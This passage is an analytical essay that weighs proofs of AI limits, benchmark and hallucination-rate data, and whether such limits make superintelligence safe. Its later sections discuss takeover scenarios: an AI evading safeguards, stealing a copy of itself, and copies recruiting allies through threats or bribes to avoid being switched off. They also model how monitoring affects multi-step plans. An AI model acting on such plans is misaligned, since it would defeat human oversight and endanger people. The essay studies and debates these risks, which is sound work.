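Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, base their argument on the amount of computation a transformer does. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token by a list of $d$ numbers, and processing a prompt of $N$ tokens takes roughly $N^2 d$ arithmetic operations, however difficult the question is. In their test, one small Llama model performed 109,243,372,873 operations on any prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt was a request to explain renewable energy or a number puzzle.

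The Sikkas' theorem concerns a prompt containing a task that takes at least $n^3$ steps, where $n$ is smaller than $N$. They claim that the model will "unavoidably hallucinate", and they count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it without doing the calculation properly. The proof cites the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that computers can solve more problems when given sufficiently more time. They also infer that one model cannot check another's work on such tasks.

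The proof has several gaps. The 1965 theorem guarantees that some problems need the extra time, but not that a task needs it just because the familiar method is slow. One of the Sikkas' examples is multiplying tables of numbers, which can be done faster than $n^3$.

The theorem also doesn't account for the size of $d$. Because $n$ is smaller than $N$, $n^3$ can exceed $N^2 d$ only if $n$ is larger than $d$. A task with 100 items needs a million steps, and a model with a $d$ of 3,000 performs at least 30 million operations on the prompt. The model therefore has enough operations for the task, though it might still get the answer wrong.

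The most serious gap is that the bound covers the computation for one token, while an answer can contain many. The Llama model used about 6.4 billion operations per token, so if it wrote 100,000 tokens of reasoning before its answer, it would perform at least 640 trillion operations. The Sikkas doubt that such reasoning helps, partly because each step is still limited to the same amount of computation. But many small steps can add up to a large calculation, as they do when a person multiplies two long numbers on paper.

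Their other, better reason is that a model can produce only a limited number of tokens, and some tasks need more. They cite experiments by Apple researchers in which reasoning models failed on large versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Twenty disks require $2^{20} - 1$ moves, or more than a million, so a model that has to write down each move may run out of tokens. However, a model with access to a computer can write and run a few lines of code that print all the moves.

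Checking is often easier than the Sikkas suggest. Their example is verifying that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Without shortcuts, the checker would have to compare it with about 10^17 other routes. The Held–Karp method can do the check in about 400 million steps, less than 1% of the operations the Llama model used on 17 tokens. A model could run that method as a program. The Sikkas grant that several models together can do more than one model alone, and they mention work on combining models with other software.

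The impossibility claims were right about a model that has to answer immediately, without writing out intermediate steps or using tools. Such a model cannot carry out an arbitrarily long calculation, and an agent that skips the intermediate steps when a task needs them will make mistakes.

### Exam scores and open problems

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name that tests expert knowledge and reasoning in many disciplines. The best model at the time scored 8% on the full set of questions. Claude Fable 5 later scored 53%, according to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, although it refused to answer 9% of the questions. Its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 74.2% with tools in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The tools may account for some of the increase, but people also use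 these systems with tools.

Mathematics changed even faster. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) recalls that a few years ago people mocked leading models because they could not reliably multiply numbers. He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 were resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, more than from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous problem of all.

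This does not mean that AI can solve every problem it is given. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines the results that OpenAI released on October 6. The company had given a model about 4,000 problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. It classed 63% of those results as full solutions and 27% as solutions of special cases. The average result took about three hours of ordinary computing.

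The release also shows how outside checkers help. Lean is a program that checks every step of a proof written in its formal language. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean certificate. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. One proof about the Riemann zeta function ran to 199 pages, but its formal statement took only nine lines, so a mathematician can confirm that Lean checked the right claim without reading the whole proof.

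Aaronson writes that the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was verified in Lean before any person had understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards such a proof for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Translating proofs into a form that a computer can check has also become quicker. Anthropic reports that its new model translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

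None of these achievements contradicts a theorem. High exam scores do not show that a machine behaves like a person, so van Rooij and colleagues could still be right that today's systems are poor models of the human mind. But they also wrote that the performance of AI "cannot scale up", and performance on difficult reasoning tasks has scaled up. An agent can become much more capable without becoming more human-like, as chess programs did.

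### How often models guess

Most questions have no equivalent of Lean, and models still make things up when answering them. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent firm that tests AI models, measures this with a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. In the rest, the model mostly admitted that it did not know. The firm found very large differences in this rate in October and November 2026.

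| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

Suppose two models each answer 60% of the questions correctly. One gives false answers to 59% of the rest, or about 24% of all questions. The other gives false answers to 4% of the rest, or fewer than 2% of all questions. The second model is more useful to someone who cannot check the answers, although both would get the same score on an exam that counts only correct answers.

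Exams that don't deduct points for wrong answers encourage guessing. On a one-point question, a guess with a 10% chance of being right adds a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" adds nothing. If a wrong answer instead loses a full point, guessing raises the average score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Training a model to score well on exams without a penalty may therefore make it guess more.

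Knowing more and guessing less are separate improvements. Claude Fable 5 took the lead on AA-Omniscience in June mainly by getting more answers right. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that the newer Claude Opus 5 hallucinates more than Fable 5 and recalls fewer facts. A model with a low hallucination rate may also be declining questions that it would have got right.

The theorem by Xu and colleagues applies equally to all four models in the table, so it cannot explain why one guesses 15 times as often as another. They also mention a more relevant statistical result by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, who proved that a model trained only to predict text must hallucinate at some minimum rate if its probabilities are well calibrated, even if the text contains no errors. Roughly, a model can learn what a birthday looks like from millions of examples, but it cannot work out one person's birthday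 from the others. Developers can still train it to admit that it doesn't know, and the low rates for the Gemini models suggest that this works. Models still hallucinate, but how often depends heavily on how developers train and test them.

### Judging the next proof

These cases suggest ways to check any new proof that AI cannot do something. The quickest is Guerzhoy's substitution, which replaces the disputed task with one that AI already does to see whether the proof still works. If it does, either the proof is wrong or its conclusion means less than it seems to. Van Rooij and colleagues' argument fails this test. The argument by Xu and colleagues holds up as mathematics, but only because it defines "hallucination" much more broadly than ordinary use does.

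A proof's relevance also depends on which system it covers. The Sikkas' bound applies to a model that produces one token, while companies sell models that reason at length, run programs and consult other models. A limit on one component may no longer apply to the whole system when engineers add another. Relevance also depends on how a proof defines its terms. In their survey of impossibility results, Brcic and Yampolskiy put a question mark against the definition of "superhuman" in the proof that superhuman AI is unpredictable. They list the claim that people cannot reliably interrupt an AI as unproved, because it holds only under limited assumptions.

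Three well-known arguments are too few to show that proofs of limits generally fail, and people are more likely to remember the arguments that AI seemed to refute. Many limits have held. No model has decoded a properly used one-time pad or guessed random codes at a better rate than chance, and AI progress gives no reason to expect that one will. If a proof that something is impossible fails, that is also not evidence that it will happen. Guerzhoy agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI to be inevitable.

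A theorem would deserve much more weight if it set a minimum error rate for a complete system, with its tools, on questions that people actually ask. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) comes closer to this by studying how often algorithms must make mistakes when they see examples from an unknown set of correct strings and have to produce new ones. Some families of sets force a higher rate of mistakes than others, and for some families no algorithm can guarantee even one correct string. But these results allow an adversary to choose the examples, which chatbot users seldom do.

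## Whether limits make superintelligence safe

Even a sound proof that AI can never do something leaves open whether AI is dangerous, since an AI may be able to do great harm without that ability. To get from limits to safety, a sceptic has to establish where the limits lie and what it would take to overpower people. The full inference has four steps:

1. Every agent has limits.
2. In the abilities that matter for seizing power, those limits lie at or near the human level.
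3. An AI that does not go well beyond the human level in those abilities cannot cause a catastrophe.
4. So fear of superintelligence is misplaced.

Both sides accept that every agent has limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limits, yet they think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence. *Complexity no Bar to AI* concludes that complexity theory shows at most that "neither humans nor AIs are omnipotent". Limits also apply to the people who would have to contain an AI, as the containment theorem of Alfonseca and colleagues illustrates.

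The argument therefore needs both the low ceiling in step 2 and the claim in step 3 that AI near the human level is harmless. If the ceiling is high, an AI could become far more capable than people. A low ceiling would not keep people safe if human-level AI is already dangerous.

### The case for a low ceiling

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the limit for machines is below the human level. To support their book's claim that nobody can adequately model the human mind, they argue that such complex systems are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many cases differs from what happens over time in a single case.

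They borrow an example from Ole Peters, who studies this problem in economics. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the expected average wealth of a group of players grows by 5% a round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss together multiply wealth by 0.9. If many players start with $100 each, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average should be about $13,000 because a few players win enormous amounts.

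Machine learning relies on the related assumption that a system will face situations from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never satisfies this assumption, so success in training does not guarantee success afterwards. But a system can work well without a guarantee. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain is a physical system that responds sensibly to new situations without preparation. Evolution produced the brain without a mathematical model, and they do not show that training could never produce another system that handles new situations.

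They also predict that machines will fail on sequences of symbols absent from their training material. They published this prediction on October 9, 2026, three days after OpenAI's mass release of AI-generated mathematics. A new proof is by definition absent from the training material. Much of their paper criticises the tests developers use to measure AI, for example because the questions leak into the training data. They concede that bad tests do not prove their thesis.

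Katja Grace argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022; "x-risk" is short for existential risk) that some tasks leave little room for improvement. People already solve Rubik's cubes reliably, and if forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no machine can design one that is twice as good. If most important tasks are like this, people would soon get better at resisting better advertising, and brilliant AI prosecutors would face equally brilliant AI defence lawyers. Science would have a short golden age, and after that it would be very fast only where thinking had been the main delay.

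Grace, however, expects a lot of headroom in tasks limited by thinking speed, tasks people do with clumsy methods, and contests, where it matters only who is better. Seizing power is a contest, and much of it depends on fast thinking, so by her criteria many of the relevant abilities have ample headroom. She guesses that there is a lot of headroom overall, but says this isn't obvious.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), Francis Heylighen expects diminishing returns from reasoning outside well-structured fields. He grants that more computing power greatly improves performance in chess, programming and theorem proving. But most decisions concern people, markets or ecosystems, about which reliable information is limited. Statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no system can predict who will commit which crime at which moment. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he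 thinks much of the prediction error in such fields is irreducible.

He also argues that no agent could remove every obstacle to its goal. An AI obsessed with making paperclips would have to consider rust, termites, sunspots, nesting birds and so on without end. If it replaced wood with metal to avoid termites, it would get more rust. Nor could it search through all possible plans. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give

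$$30^{60} \approx 4 \times 10^{88}$$

sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe.

No planner can search every possible sequence of actions, which rules out a perfect planner, but chess programs beat every human while examining a tiny fraction of the possible sequences of moves. An AI trying to avoid being switched off can likewise ignore most irrelevant details, such as nesting birds. Heylighen himself explains that language models avoid the impossible search by going straight to plausible next steps. His point that agents lack information is stronger, but it does not show that people already learn nearly everything they could from the information they have.

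Most of Heylighen's paper is about motives. He thinks language models have no drive to dominate anyone, because they did not evolve to survive. If he is right, that would be reassuring whether or not AI has limits.

### Intelligence without power

Grace also gives reasons to believe step 3. Elephants are far more intelligent than gnats but do not rule them. By the rough estimates she cites, people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average intelligence. Money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty also bring power, and an AI might have few of these.

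Her main example compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. Bob owes his power to what millions of other people discovered and to the institutions that let him use it. An AI as intelligent as one person, or somewhat more intelligent, would therefore probably not outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the extraordinary mathematician John von Neumann.

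This is a good argument against the scenario in which a single, slightly superhuman AI invents overwhelming weapons by itself in a week, but it is much weaker against scenarios in which AI systems have read most of what society has written down and can work together. Grace's own best guess is that AI would be better than people at absorbing shared knowledge and coordinating, which might leave it in a stronger position than the usual argument assumes. The gnats are not a comforting example either, because they thrive by being numerous and breeding quickly, and software can multiply faster than any insect.

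### A plan with ten steps

Some takeover stories require astonishing foresight, such as the one in which a boxed AI makes a single remark that leads to everyone's death. The story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book is less extreme but still involves many steps. An AI called Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biological laboratories, starts a pandemic and invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Jakub Kraus (2025) objects that an AI would be far from certain to overcome so many obstacles. Developers could pay more attention to warning signs, AI companies and laboratories could improve their security, and other AI systems could monitor Sable's messages and memory.

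A simple calculation shows how much skill such a plan requires. Suppose it has ten steps, all of which must succeed, and the planner has the same chance $p$ at each, independently of the others. If it can retry each step up to $r$ times, the whole plan succeeds with probability

$$P = \left(1 - (1-p)^{r+1}\right)^{10}$$

| Chance of success per attempt | No retries | One retry per step | Two retries per step |
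|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 66% | 92% |
| 98% | 82% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

Without retries, the better planner succeeds more than seven times as often as the weaker one, although its advantage at each step is only 18 percentage points. The sceptic is right that mistakes are a serious problem in long plans, but the better planner still has a 2% error rate at each step, which is far from perfect foresight. Even if some limit kept every agent's success rate at each step to 90%, an agent at that limit would complete the plan 35% of the time, about three times as often as one at 80%.

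Retries help the weaker planner most. This counts against step 3, since it means an AI could be dangerous without being much better than people at any one step of a plan.

But failures can alert people. Suppose half of failures expose the plan and end it, and the planner can retry once after any other failure. The chance of success is then 28% for the weaker planner and 90% for the stronger one. Good monitoring would therefore help a great deal against the weaker planner but much less against the stronger one, unless it also made the steps harder.

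In practice, the steps of a plan are not independent, and defenders respond to what the planner does. A comment on the LessWrong copy of Heninger and Johnson's essay points out that agents who keep correcting what happens around them can cancel a cleverer agent's interference with much less intelligence than it has, unless the cleverer agent can disable them. Longer plans also favour the defenders. With 50 steps and no retries, even the planner with a 98% chance of success at each step completes the plan only 36% of the time.

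### The parable of the worms

Gwern's parable in *Complexity no Bar to AI* is about how high the limit on intelligence is. Two worms with 302 neurons each live in a manure pile and discuss whether a far superior creature, a "transworm", could exist. Crawlviati thinks so. Slimeplicius replies that mazes become exponentially harder as they grow, so extra neurons would bring less and less benefit and need more and more food. He adds that any transworm would rise so slowly that the worms could gather and crush it, and asks to see a living example. A week later the owner sells the farm to a property developer, and a steamroller flattens the pile.

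Slimeplicius is right that mazes are hard and that neurons take a lot of resources, but he wrongly assumes that nothing can therefore be much more intelligent than a worm. People face the same resource limits and the same mathematics, yet they built a road over the pile without needing to solve every maze.

A sceptic can answer that Gwern chose worms knowing that something far more capable exists, but nobody knows this about people. Slimeplicius calls the case for transworms an appeal to ignorance, and the parable alone does not refute that charge. It shows that a mind can believe it is near a ceiling when it is far below it, but gives no evidence of how much room there is above people.

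Fox considers what would have to be true if machines could match general human intelligence but never far surpass it. One possibility is that for every activity in which machines dominate people, there is another in which people dominate machines. He observes that this becomes harder to defend as machines win in more fields. *The Problem*, which argues that AI could cause human extinction, states that there "isn't a ceiling at human-level capabilities". A participant in the LessWrong discussion of the piece adds that once AI can compete with professionals at a task, people usually cannot keep up for more than a few years.

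That pattern holds in chess but not in every field. In forecasting, AI has caught up with the best people without clearly passing them, and both may be near the limit of what can be predicted. A sceptic could accept that AI can far surpass people in mathematics and programming, and still expect little room to surpass them in politics. But an AI that was far better than people at breaking into computers would have a large advantage even if it were only their equal in politics.

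### Would limits have protected other animals?

The four steps face the same objection as the arguments from chaos and the no free lunch theorems, which is that they would also have ruled out human success. People now largely decide whether other apes survive, even though general limits applied to early humans as much as to those apes. By the reasoning in the four steps, early humans would have posed no threat to other apes.

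Sceptics can reasonably answer with Grace's example of Alice and Bob. If human power comes from knowledge and cooperation built up over a very long time, an AI might also need a long time to become powerful, and people would be watching. But people have already written down much of what they know and connected their machines to one another, so an AI would not have to start from scratch.

Grace applies the same kind of test to the argument that AI will cause disaster, replacing "AI" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals that do not match humanity's, seek power and do things no individual could. The argument therefore seems to show that corporations will destroy the world, which few people believe. One reply is that corporations consist of people, who can refuse orders, resign or go to the police. Grace answers that the argument about AI should then state this difference explicitly.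 That demand is fair and easy to meet, because a company run entirely by AI would have no employees to object.

### Speed, copies and numbers

Step 3 faces its most direct challenge from Holden Karnofsky. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), he argues that AI could defeat humanity without being more intelligent than people. He imagines an AI that can do roughly any intellectual work that a person can do from a computer. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer could afterwards use the same machines to run a great many copies. With figures adapted from a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes 10^30 operations for training and 10^14 operations per second for each copy:

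$$\frac{10^{30}}{10^{14}} = 10^{16} \text{ seconds} \approx 300 \text{ million years}$$

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year. They would outnumber the US armed forces, including reserves, by more than 100 to one and equal about 6% of the world's working-age population. They could earn money and rent more computers. To avoid being switched off, they could recruit human allies with payments, threats or promises, and run on servers those allies legally owned. Karnofsky assumes for the sake of argument that the copies want to overthrow humanity, and considers only whether they could do it.

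*Some thoughts on AI could defeat all of us combined* objects that the essay it responds to assumes the AIs would coordinate smoothly, perhaps better than any humans could. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within about a year, or that so many would be useful outside certain industries. It still finds a takeover plausible, and does not think one would require such a large number.

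The number of copies depends heavily on the assumptions. If training took only 10^26 operations and running a copy took as much compute as before, the calculation would give about 32,000 copies, fewer than the number of people many large companies employ. But Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which would turn 32,000 copies into 32 million in three years if all of the growth went into running them. Over ten years at that rate, each AI system running today could become more systems than there are people.

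Digital minds also have some advantages in coordination. A human organisation has to train each recruit, while developers can copy a program together with everything it has learned, and identical systems can share new lessons directly. However, identical copies have the same blind spots, so a trick that fools one may also fool the others.

Speed is a further advantage. An AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do nearly two years' worth of thinking in a week. Laboratory experiments would take as long as ever, but negotiations, break-ins and trading might move too fast for people to keep up. In the chess games with missing pieces, strong humans did much better when they had more time, and a fast AI would leave them less. A comment on the essay by Heninger and Johnson describes a hypothetical group of ten trillion unusually smart people working together at 100 times normal speed.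 They would not be omniscient, and chaos would limit their forecasts, but they would be far more capable than humanity is now.

A sceptic's better reply is that people would have AI too. A comment on *The Problem* argues that if AI of roughly human ability exists for several years before wildly superhuman AI, the world will be very different by the time the stronger systems arrive. Defenders could have used the earlier systems to secure computers and watch for misbehaviour. Cold Takes answers that such a balance of power would not help if the AI systems cooperated with each other against people. Whether they would cooperate depends on their goals and on how well people can check them, so limits on intelligence alone do not determine the outcome.

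### From general limits to particular feats

A takeover would consist of particular feats, such as breaking into a data centre, raising money or winning over an official. To show that limits prevent a takeover, a sceptic would have to find a feat that every route to power requires and that some limit rules out. Genewein and colleagues warn that general limits rarely allow predictions about particular feats.

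In computer security, for example, we can't use theorems about hard problems to estimate how many flaws remain in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers. Genewein and colleagues cite a 2026 OpenAI project in which AI found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux's core. Each would let someone who already has limited access to a machine gain more control over it. Defenders can repair these flaws, but an attacker with the same ability could have exploited them.

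According to Gwern, a useful estimate would have to connect an AI's computing power and data to its performance on many tasks, and then connect that performance to economic, military or social results, allowing for any extra resources the AI could obtain. Nobody has done this well enough to establish an upper limit on what an AI could do in a conflict.

Sceptics can fairly reply that the same gap affects predictions of disaster, since a feat may be impossible even if no known law forbids it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to get around its lack of data with simulations and faster laboratories, but Kraus doubts that inventing self-replicating microscopic factories would be easy, especially for an AI only moderately better than people. Kraus's doubt weakens scenarios that depend on exotic technology more than it weakens Karnofsky's, which can start with rented servers, stolen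 passwords and bribes.

### Machines larger than people

Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues (2017) published *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines*, an April Fools' Day parody arguing that no machine could ever be larger than a person. They conceded that lamp posts exceed human size "in narrow dimensions", but denied that any machine could be larger in general. Several of their seven arguments closely resemble serious arguments about intelligence.

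| Parody argument about size | Serious argument about intelligence |
|---|---|
| Nobody fully understands how a human body grows, so nobody can build a larger machine | Nobody can model the human mind, so nobody can build its equal (Landgrebe and Smith) |
| Height, weight and volume are different things, so "larger than a human" has no meaning | Nobody can rank minds on a single scale (Kelly) |
| People can stand on chairs or on each other's shoulders, so they already have universal largeness | People can already understand anything that anyone can explain (Deutsch) |
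| A machine and a person together are always larger than the machine alone | People with AI tools can keep up with AI (Barak and Edelman) |
| Quantum mechanics and Gödel's theorem, with some irrelevant algebra, rule out large machines | Gödel's theorem shows that minds are not machines, and quantum physics explains why (Lucas and Penrose) |

The parody works because cranes and ships exist. An argument that would also rule out cranes is flawed, whether or not its conclusion about intelligence is true. Guerzhoy applied this test to the proof that nobody can create human-like AI by machine learning.

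Defenders of the serious arguments can answer that intelligence, unlike size, is not easy to measure, and they can add premises that the parody lacks. Barak and Edelman, for instance, give specific reasons to expect little advantage from intelligence in long-range planning, and nothing similar holds for size. Jokes about chairs also do not answer Grace's point about legal rights and money. In one respect, though, the serious arguments are weaker than the parody suggests, because a person standing on a machine always adds height, but a person who helps a modern chess program adds nothing.

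### Who has to prove what

Holden Karnofsky writes on his blog, Cold Takes, that the world contains few things that could end civilisation if they tried. He thinks that before people build one, they should ask why it wouldn't be dangerous rather than why it would. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio takes a similar approach in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*. He finds the basic case for danger compelling, and he starts from it when answering most arguments for a "no worry" conclusion.

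Thorstad instead places the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion, asking them for very strong evidence. Both demands are reasonable, because predicting an explosion and concluding that superintelligence is safe are different claims, and each needs support. Doubts about an explosion do not prove that superintelligence is safe, especially since Karnofsky's scenario does not depend on one.

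The same applies to people who are nearly certain of disaster. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5%, and Kraus considers such confidence premature. Grace finds existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern" but sees no grounds for thinking it overwhelmingly likely. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that existing work already answers her objections, or that a slightly different argument avoids them. Even if her objections stand, a substantial risk remains, as she says herself.

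The argument from limits has a particular difficulty here, because it needs two uncertain claims at once. Suppose a sceptic is 80% sure that the ceiling is near the human level. Suppose she is also 80% sure that, if so, AI cannot cause a catastrophe. Together these give

$$0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$$

so the argument makes her only 64% sure of safety. She may have other reasons to feel safe, such as confidence that developers can control an AI's goals, but limits alone leave 36% unaccounted for. That is not a 36% chance of catastrophe, since an AI that could cause one might never try. To reach 99% by this argument alone, she would need to be about 99.5% sure of each claim.

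How much risk is acceptable also depends on the decision being made. Kraus writes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, and Garfinkel and colleagues jokingly compare worrying about unlikely dangers to supporting seat belts. A small risk is enough to justify modest precautions such as better security at AI companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty that would shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence. That would be far more burdensome, so justifying it requires stronger evidence that the danger is real and that less drastic measures would fail.
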